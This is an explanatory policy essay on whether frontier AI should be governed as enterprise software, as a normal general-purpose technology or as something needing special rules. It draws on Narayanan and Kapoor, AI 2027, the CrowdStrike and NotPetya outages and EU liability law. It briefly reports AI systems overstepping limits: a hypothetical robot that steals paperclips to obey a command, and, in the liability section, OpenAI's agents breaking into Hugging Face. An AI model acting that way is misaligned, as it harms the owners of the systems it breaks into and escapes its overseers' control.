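# Is AI a Normal Technology? Enterprise Software, Catastrophic Risk and the Case for Special Policy

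## What "normal technology" means in AI policy

Governments, companies and investors have to decide what kind of technology advanced artificial intelligence is before they can decide how to treat it. A company that buys payroll software signs a contract with the vendor, and if the program gets the wages wrong, the company can complain, ask for a refund or sue. Electricity is used throughout the economy and is subject to wiring codes, inspections and, in many countries, its own regulator. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, might belong with payroll software, electricity or neither. Ezra Klein put the question "What kind of technology is this?" at the centre of the American debate over AI when he introduced *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an episode of a New York Times podcast.

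Much of the argument now depends on what "normal" means. A *normal technology* may be important, but people can expect its effects and risks to follow the pattern of earlier technologies, so ordinary institutions such as courts, regulators and insurers can handle them. A technology is *non-normal* if its possible harms or its pace of change justify rules that don't apply to ordinary products. Some authors say "abnormal" instead. *Enterprise software* is software that vendors sell to organisations under contract to run business tasks such as payroll.

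The phrase dates from April 2025, when the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They objected to the tendency of both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI as something like a separate species. They said they were stating a worldview and would not answer every counter-argument. Two weeks earlier, another group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses human abilities, and readers have paired the two texts ever since.

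### The basic terms

Whether an AI model is "frontier" depends on the date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it was released in 2023, but it is not one now. It can also depend on the field. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a model that comes close to the best in areas where its abilities could be dangerous, even if it lags at other tasks.

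Their framework, developed jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, covers *open-weight models*. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its answers. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy, run and alter the model. A hospital can run it on its own machines to keep patient records on site, but a fraudster can also retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. People often call these models "open source", though developers usually keep the training data and training process private. Tse and colleagues stress that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

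A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It first lit houses and later made the refrigerator and the computer possible. Payroll software is useful but has not led to inventions like these.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay distinguishes four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, which learns to produce text from enormous quantities of it. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a chatbot for lawyers. Adoption is one law firm's decision to use the chatbot. *Diffusion* is the technology's spread through society as more firms adopt it. This spread may require changes to how the profession bills clients and trains juniors, or even to the rules of court.

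*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. *Misalignment* is when a system acts against the intent of its developer or user, which can happen without anyone meaning harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. The robot follows the command literally and ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, which the owner didn't intend.

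*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or severe, lasting damage to society. The term describes the size of a harm, not its cause. An engineered pandemic that terrorists prepared with a model's help would be catastrophic misuse, while the password emails are misuse but not catastrophic. Laws that use the concept set different thresholds for it.

Lawyers distinguish between rules that apply before harm occurs and rules that apply after it. *Ex ante rules* apply before: a driver must pass a test before taking a car on the road, and a state could require a developer to test a model before releasing it. *Ex post rules* apply afterwards, chiefly through liability and enforcement, as when the victim of a crash sues the driver. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, on whom Narayanan and Kapoor draw, count risk analysis and precaution as ex ante approaches and liability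 and resilience as ex post ones. *Resilience* is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a mixture of both kinds, since it involves action before and after harm. For example, a company makes backups before an attack and needs them afterwards.

They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, policy that limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. Examples include licences to build powerful models, export controls on the chips that train them and bans on open weights.

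### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor explain at the start of their essay that "AI is normal technology" combines three claims. The first is a description of current AI as a tool that people can control. The second is a prediction that, in the foreseeable future, AI's effects will arrive gradually, as those of electricity did. The third is a prescription that people should keep control of AI, largely by means they already know, which they can do without drastic government intervention.

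It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another, as the *AI 2027* team does. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a statement the team wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor in late 2025, calls AI a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. By that they meant systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. Both groups agreed that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal. They therefore shared the description of AI as of 2025 but disagreed on the prediction. The *AI 2027* team thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. The two groups also agreed on part of the prescription, since both wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the systems,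 and governments to hire people who understand them.

Other combinations are just as coherent. An official might accept the description and the prediction but still want special rules in case the prediction is wrong. Another might expect AI to break every historical pattern but oppose a licensing scheme because they think it would be unenforceable.

The three senses are hard to separate in practice, even for the people who distinguished them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) called their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", because they think human choices will decide which future comes about. They also wrote that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". This combines a factual claim ("are") with a policy recommendation ("should be"), which a reader has to separate before testing the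 thesis.

The prediction is also conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The 2025 guide had already included a footnote saying that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement were achieved, but by 2026 the condition was part of the main claim.

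### What the word does not mean

A "normal" technology can still transform society, and in ways that are hard to predict. The original essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both changed the world greatly. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that cars and social media had social effects that no one could have predicted from the technology itself, and they expect the same of AI.

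A normal technology can still be risky and regulated. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a post on a law-and-economics blog, lists electricity, aviation and pharmaceuticals as plainly risky and says the difficulty is finding "where the risk attaches". Aircraft and medicines need official approval before anyone may sell them. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology can support similar rules for an AI system that diagnoses patients, because these are medical rules that would apply to any diagnostic device.

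It takes some care, then, to say what would count as *special* policy. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, propose a scale with three factors. An intervention is more extraordinary

- the more it restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate and nobody has yet demonstrated;
- the more it burdens actors who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a toolmaker whose customers turn out to be criminals;
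- the more it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

A measure need not meet all three tests to count, but the authors want a stronger justification the more tests it meets. An emergency order barring a company from releasing a model because hackers might one day exploit it would rank high on all three, while a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would rank low.

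Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, as the guide restates it, is only that societies should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They say "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but readers would not have known from it what the essay was against. They deny that they sort technologies into "normal" and "abnormal" buckets, but the public debate has treated "normal" as a classification. The word has also attracted critics. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect magazine in 2025, was deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried by the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, treats the label as rhetoric and declines to use it.

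The alternatives to the term "normal technology" are no more neutral. In September 2026 President Trump proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI be called "super intelligence". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) used the speech to argue that such terms distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect their concern.

### Two questions in one word

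AI could be normal in two senses. *Economic normality* means that AI will change output, jobs and firms at roughly the pace, and in roughly the manner, of earlier general-purpose technologies. *Safety normality* means that existing institutions, with reasonable improvements, can contain the damage from misuse, accidents and misalignment. Employment figures are relevant to economic normality, but they are almost no use for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

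AI's economic effects depend on diffusion. A hospital that wants to gain much from AI has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulators and rewrite its procedures, all of which takes time. An attacker can skip these steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan observe, so their case on misuse rests instead on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to both, and its danger depends on which of them gains more from it and on how much society has invested in resilience.

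Someone can therefore believe that AI is a normal technology in its economic effects but not in its safety risks. Many readers of the original essay hold this view, including the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) traces the most urgent policy disputes to disagreement about whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the position is coherent, because their arguments on the two subjects barely overlap. The reverse is also possible: AI might replace office workers within five years while police and security firms kept fraud and hacking manageable. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, makes a narrower claim about how people are adopting generative AI, which does not settle how dangerous the technology is.

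### Three positions

People who want to govern AI as *enterprise software* see a frontier model as another product that a vendor supplies to a customer. They think contracts, existing law and liability after the fact should deal with its failures, as they would for a payroll system.

Those who see AI as a *normal general-purpose technology*, most prominently Narayanan and Kapoor, expect it to change the economy over decades, as deeply as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience, regulate particular uses, and avoid nonproliferation policies, which restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI.

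People who see AI as an abnormal technology think that its speed, its dangers or both will exceed what ordinary institutions can handle, and many of them want special rules before the harm occurs. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that it expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years.

Two of these positions count AI as normal but lead to different policies, because electricity has always needed rules beyond those for office software. For a legislature, the choice determines how much new regulation and how many new institutions to create. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulation if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. The classification also affects investment. According to an essay from the technology publisher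 O'Reilly, the belief that AI is unprecedented has shaped investment and economic expectations as well as government policy. An investor who thinks of an AI developer as a software vendor will value it on its contracts and renewals, while one who expects AI to resemble electricity will accept a much longer wait for returns.

Whether AI is a normal technology affects how insurers can price its risks. They price car insurance from records of past accidents, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a probability based on similar events. Insurers could do the same for a frontier model if it is like payroll software, which has decades of claims behind it. If the model is unlike any earlier technology, they have no such record and must either guess at a premium or exclude the risk from the policy.

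## The case for governing AI like enterprise software

Contracts, audits and court cases have governed business software for decades. Those who favor treating AI as enterprise software want to govern it the same way. Most of the rules are private, agreed between the buyer and the vendor.

### How companies buy and control business software

Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its nurses. It writes down what the program has to do and invites vendors to bid. Its staff test the most promising programs on old rotas and reject any that puts the same nurse on two wards at once. The hospital's security team will probably also ask for an outside audit, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how well a vendor protects its customers' data.

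The contract then sets what the vendor owes if the software fails. In a service-level agreement, the vendor might promise 99.9 percent availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If the vendor misses the target, it reduces the customer's next bill. Another clause caps what the vendor can owe for other losses, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap usually does not apply if the vendor was grossly negligent or caused the harm on purpose. Vendors argue that caps keep prices down, because a company could not charge a hospital only $50,000 a year if it had to cover every loss the hospital might suffer.

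Vendors keep changing business software after they sell it. When someone finds a flaw, the vendor sends out a patch, and careful customers test it on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Vendors and customers both assume that they can repair most mistakes after release.

The state mostly leaves enterprise software alone unless it is used for something dangerous. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees software that controls aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software in medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees software in reactors, as the computer scientist Arkoudas notes in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*. The aviation guidelines, DO-178C, sort code into five levels by what would happen if it failed. Code that could bring down the aircraft needs far more checking than code that runs the films in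 the cabin. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks to write audit and exit rights into contracts with important technology suppliers.

These rules depend on how the software is used. A hospital can use an image viewer for its staff newsletter without anyone's permission, but a company that sells the same viewer for diagnosing fractures has to meet FDA requirements.

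### Why nobody licenses software in general

Medicines are regulated more strictly. The FDA requires a developer to test a new drug in the laboratory and on people, and to prove that it is safe enough, before selling it. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses this requirement as its example of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that scientific uncertainty about serious harm justifies strict control of a technology's release. Neither the United States nor the EU has ever required this kind of approval for software in general.

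Arkoudas attributes this to the variety of software. A student's tic-tac-toe program and a reactor's control system are both software, and any rule broad enough to cover both would be too vague to enforce. Approving software would also be difficult in practice because, unlike a drug, which stays the same molecule while it is on sale, a program may change every week. A regulator that approved one version would soon have to approve hundreds.

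In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which kept restrictions on the internet light even though the internet was growing at unprecedented speed. Arkoudas also credits that decision, and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, with letting the internet flourish.

### The argument for treating AI the same way

Arkoudas thinks AI is as varied as software and that licensing all of it makes as little sense as licensing all software. People will use AI systems for throwaway experiments, hobbies and internal paperwork as well as for serious decisions. He points out that governments outlaw stabbing people but don't regulate the making of knives. On this view, using a language model to draft a birthday invitation needs no rule. If a bank uses the same model to refuse a loan, lending law should apply as it would if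 a clerk had refused it.

The trade association BSA | The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Salesforce, similarly asks legislators to limit new duties to high-risk uses. It also asks them to divide those duties between the developer that builds a system and the company that deploys it, because the two know different things about it.

AEI's case for regulating AI by use is unusual because it starts from the claim that AI has changed. It says language models such as ChatGPT belong to a different computing paradigm from the "big data" systems that regulators had in mind when they wrote rules like the EU's AI Act. AEI argues that risk frameworks built on the precautionary principle suit the newer models badly, so it prefers case-based rules for specific applications. But the same premise could support other conclusions, because if the new models are so different that regulators'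 methods for assessing them no longer work, a hospital's purchasing department may not be able to assess them much better.

A second argument is that existing law already covers most of the harms people fear from AI, including fraud, discrimination and negligence. In April 2023 four American agencies, among them the Federal Trade Commission, jointly declared that their existing powers extended to automated systems. Some ordinary cases have since supported this view. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 because the airline's chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and applied the normal law of negligent misrepresentation. Later that year a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, a large vendor of personnel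 software, over claims that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The applicant relied on civil rights statutes that date back to the 1960s. Both disputes involved an identifiable victim, a company to sue and a loss that money could compensate.

Broad rules can also burden harmless uses and small companies. A duty to test and document every model applies to one used for birthday invitations as well as one used for loans, and a company with fifty thousand employees can spread the cost over far more sales than a company with five. A law aimed at large firms can therefore reduce the competition they face. Defenders of *permissionless innovation* add that people are bad at predicting which technologies will be harmful. Arkoudas recalls a German newspaper that opposed street lighting in 1819 because it would give people colds and embolden robbers. Adam Thierer, who wrote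 the 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people should be free to experiment by default and that society can deal with problems as they arise. He makes an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. So even this position leaves room for special rules, and much of the dispute over AI is about who has to make that case and how much evidence they need.

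Salesforce's *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* (2024), a summary of the company's policy paper, argues more narrowly than the others that lawmakers should treat AI for businesses differently from AI for consumers. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, says its systems work on curated data in controlled settings, have specialised inputs and outputs, must meet customers' contracts and procurement rules, and are regularly reviewed. Consumers cannot negotiate terms with a chatbot company, and Salesforce describes consumer AI as open to anyone and more prone to misuse.

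Salesforce has an obvious commercial interest in the distinction, but it seems fair. The paper cannot support treating *all* AI as enterprise software, because a frontier model that anyone can use for twenty dollars a month doesn't qualify under Salesforce's own distinction. The distinction is also blurry, since Salesforce builds some of its products on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell those same models to the public.

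### Five conditions

The arrangement for business software works well when five conditions hold:

1. The harm is bounded. Even a very bad failure costs no more than the vendor, its customers and their insurers can absorb.
2. The harm is mostly local. It falls on the customer who chose the product, and not on strangers or on thousands of other customers at once.
3. The harm is reversible. A patch or a recall stops it, and the customer can restore what it lost.
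4. The harm is traceable to someone able to pay. The victim can find out who caused it, and a court can make that person or company pay.
5. The buyer can test the product before use, and the test is a good guide to how the product will behave afterwards.

A payroll program that overpays everyone in March meets all five conditions. The sum is limited, only one employer is affected, the employer can recover the money in the April payroll, the contract identifies the vendor, and the employer could have caught the mistake by running last year's figures through the program.

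Testing is already harder with AI, even in business settings. Customers can tailor a system and use it in many contexts, so Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) recommends that developers assess "reasonably foreseeable" adverse impacts, which leaves the unforeseen ones to the customer.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Arkoudas's best evidence against special rules for AI is that ordinary software errors have done far more damage than AI has. The comparison covers only past harm, but two disasters show how large that harm can be. They are also hard tests of the five conditions.

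CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies run on their computers to detect intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update, and Windows machines that received it crashed and could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

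The harm was not local (condition 2), since one vendor's mistake stopped work at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same morning. It was reversible (condition 3), but slowly. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to visit many of the crashed machines to delete it by hand. Delta Air Lines took days to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights, which affected roughly 1.3 million people. Testing by the buyer (condition 5) did not help, because customers could delay and test new versions of Falcon, but CrowdStrike sent this type of update to everyone at once. Delta's lawsuit accused CrowdStrike of having "forced untested and faulty updates to its customers", according to the security association ASIS.

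Everyone knew within hours who was responsible, but Delta still had trouble getting paid (condition 4). Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta estimated its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be less than $10 million, under 2 percent of that amount. According to TechTarget, the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to "single-digit millions" unless Delta could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A Georgia judge let Delta try, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. By then Delta had withdrawn its product liability claim, and the judge dismissed an allegation of fraud by omission, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

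Others who lost money had even weaker claims against CrowdStrike. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the company's investors (Bloomberg Government, *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage*, 2026). Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike and sued Delta instead. That same month, another federal judge revived some of their claims and blocked others (Caulder, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, 2026). Delta may therefore have to compensate passengers for the outage, even though it could not choose when to install the update.

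### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya was a deliberate attack. Hackers from Russian military intelligence broke into the servers of a small Ukrainian company and hid a destructive program in updates to its accounting software, M.E.Doc, which businesses across Ukraine used to file their taxes. The program looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also stole passwords from the machines it infected, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

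The attackers were aiming at Ukraine, but any multinational with an office there was exposed. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drugmaker Merck about $870 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed an official estimate that the whole attack caused more than $10 billion in damage. Maersk had to reinstall some 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Only one working copy of the system that controlled access to its network survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack.

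NotPetya fit the conditions less well than CrowdStrike did. The harm spread to companies that had nothing to do with the conflict (condition 2), and an existing patch neither prevented it nor restored the lost data (condition 3). A customer had little reason to test a routine update from its regular supplier for sabotage (condition 5). Nobody responsible could be made to pay for the damage (condition 4), because the maker of M.E.Doc could not have paid $10 billion and the attackers were officers of a foreign state. American prosecutors charged six of the officers in 2020, but the charges did not compensate the victims.

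In both cases, however, the harm was bounded (condition 1). Most of the ten billion dollars in losses fell on large companies that could bear it, and within weeks ships were loading and planes were flying again. Neither the United States nor the EU responded by licensing accounting programs or security software. Condition 1 therefore seems to matter most. A system that compensates people late, partly or not at all may still be tolerable if society can recover from the worst that happens. If society can't recover, good contracts and quick patches do little to make up for that. Whether AI can be governed like enterprise software depends heavily on whether its worst failures would resemble these two.

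### Where software liability is changing

Lawmakers are changing the rules even for ordinary software. Lawyers in Europe long disagreed about whether software was a "product", which mattered because makers of defective products are liable without proof that they were careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, settles the question by treating software as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

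An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the company rebuts it. While a manufacturer controls a program's updates, it is liable for faulty ones and for failing to supply those needed for safety. It cannot limit its liability to the victim by contract. These rules partly restore condition 4 for individuals.

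The directive does much less for companies. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and it excludes property used only for work, data used for work and purely financial loss. Delta could not have used it to recover any of its $500 million, though a patient injured by a hospital's computer failure might have a claim. The same gap applies to losses caused by AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent, and that the directive would not change this because it does not cover lost money.

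Two further exceptions could matter for AI. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, so they may rely on this defence often. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable rather than the original programmers.

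National governments had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law, and many were late. By September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a survey by three lawyers who follow the directive (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe 2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly visible progress. The survey also found that national rules differed in substance. Finland, for instance, does not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, the country's first thorough revision of product liability since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas 2026). Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026).

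Januschewsky, who runs a small business and is about to release an app, thinks the directive matters more to small software companies than the AI Act does. That complicates the claim that *ex post* rules are the lighter choice for small firms, since a two-person company can now face the same no-fault claim as Microsoft. The directive offers small firms one concession by letting those that supply a software component agree in the contract that the larger manufacturer won't recover the compensation from them.

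The EU has also begun to impose general duties on software makers, whether or not anyone has sued. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited security flaws since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act covers baby monitors as well as computer programs. It is a horizontal rule of the kind that Arkoudas considers unreasonable, though it is still not a licence.

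The European Commission proposed a liability directive specifically for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Van Sparrentak argued for more law because AI is an ordinary product, whereas software vendors usually use that premise to argue for less. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a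 liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help.

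## The case that AI is a normal general-purpose technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change far more than payroll software has. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the change would be on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he and Kapoor expect it to take decades, and they think people can keep control of AI while it happens.

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced this thesis to the claim that a better model affects society through a long chain of causes. Each link takes time, and people can influence the result at each one.

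### Speed limits

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion each have their own speed limits. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the main things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
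|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Last-mile problems, unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Wider adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

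A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell reads "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, with a little innovation, and that diffusion is still far off.

Their argument depends least on the limits to invention. They note that AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and that the field sidelined neural networks, the method behind today's models, for decades. But they say their case would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use. In the guide, they told readers not to accept their argument because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, or to reject it because of a breakthrough. Rapid adoption in consequential tasks would count against their argument, but they said they had not yet seen any.

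Innovation is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably the *capability-reliability gap*. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gets each step of booking a trip right 95 percent of the time. It will get a ten-step booking entirely right only about 60 percent of the time. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a later paper, with Kapoor and Narayanan among its coauthors, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy.

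Safety concerns also slow adoption. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The test data contained that information, but on a ward a useful warning has to come before the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that complex models are hard to test under every condition in which they will be used, so careful institutions delay adopting them. Their earlier study of about 50 ways to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, found that most systems still used decades-old statistical methods.

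"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied, as its main example of slow diffusion. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity barely affected measured productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor, changed nothing else and gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned their factories around the production line. This also required hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

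Some obstacles last even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the guide that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. But they don't regard such obstacles as fixed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note that AI may discover drugs faster but clinical trials will still take years. They want researchers to ask next how to make the trials faster.

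### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods have become much more general. They picture the history of computing as a *ladder of generality*, on which each rung reduces the work a programmer has to do for a new task. Engineers had to rewire some early computers for each new calculation, while a programmable computer needed only new instructions. Machine learning replaced the instructions with examples, so a programmer could build a spam filter by collecting examples of spam instead of writing rules to detect it. With a large language model, a user can often just describe the task.

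Narayanan and Kapoor think language models have made translation applications almost trivial to build. But they don't expect a system at the top of the ladder to remove the need to build products where errors have serious consequences, or where the work depends on knowledge that employees have never written down. Even social media feeds, which run on general machine-learning models, can need about a million lines of other code.

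Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, measure progress in methods but reveal little about usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. But the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving, and a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to grade because it takes judgement, and good lawyers can disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the easier a task is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work. They prefer *uplift studies*, in which researchers give professionals a tool and measure how much it helps them in realistic conditions.

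One of their examples is now out of date. In April 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared to be modest. By July 2026, Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly, and that their own field had to adapt first. He and his colleagues now say that AI has improved fast on tasks whose results are easy to check, but they think it is falling further behind on open-ended tasks. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote for one of their tests. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but the original essay had used software engineering as an example of work that benchmarks could not capture.

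### Who sets the pace of adoption

The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, connect the tool to its record system and train its doctors, but a doctor can use ChatGPT to check a treatment plan just by typing it in. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says lawyers and programmers have taken up chatbots just as eagerly. It argues that the old statistical methods Narayanan and Kapoor found in courts and hospitals belong to the 2010s, because professionals have started using general models without waiting for their institutions.

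In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, though often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor think even that use is reasonable, because an unreliable assistant can still catch errors. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

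They conceded that people have a real reason to feel that AI is arriving faster than the internet did. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while they waited for computers to become cheaper. Now they have to decide whether to use a new AI capability as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

This answer works well for doctors, who can lose their licences, but it is weaker for AI companies, governments and armed forces, the three groups that the AI Futures Project considers most important. AI companies are lightly regulated, unusually skilled with AI and able to use a new model before anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that even a self-improving model would run into obstacles in the outside world. This may limit the model's effect on the economy, but it does not mean that the companies will be careful with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay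 leaves out military AI.

### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their case on safety by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how intelligent AI becomes than about how much power people let it have. They also think AI should be compared with people who are using AI. They believe few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner can add almost nothing to a computer's play, and they have made predictions about forecasting and persuasion that could prove them wrong.

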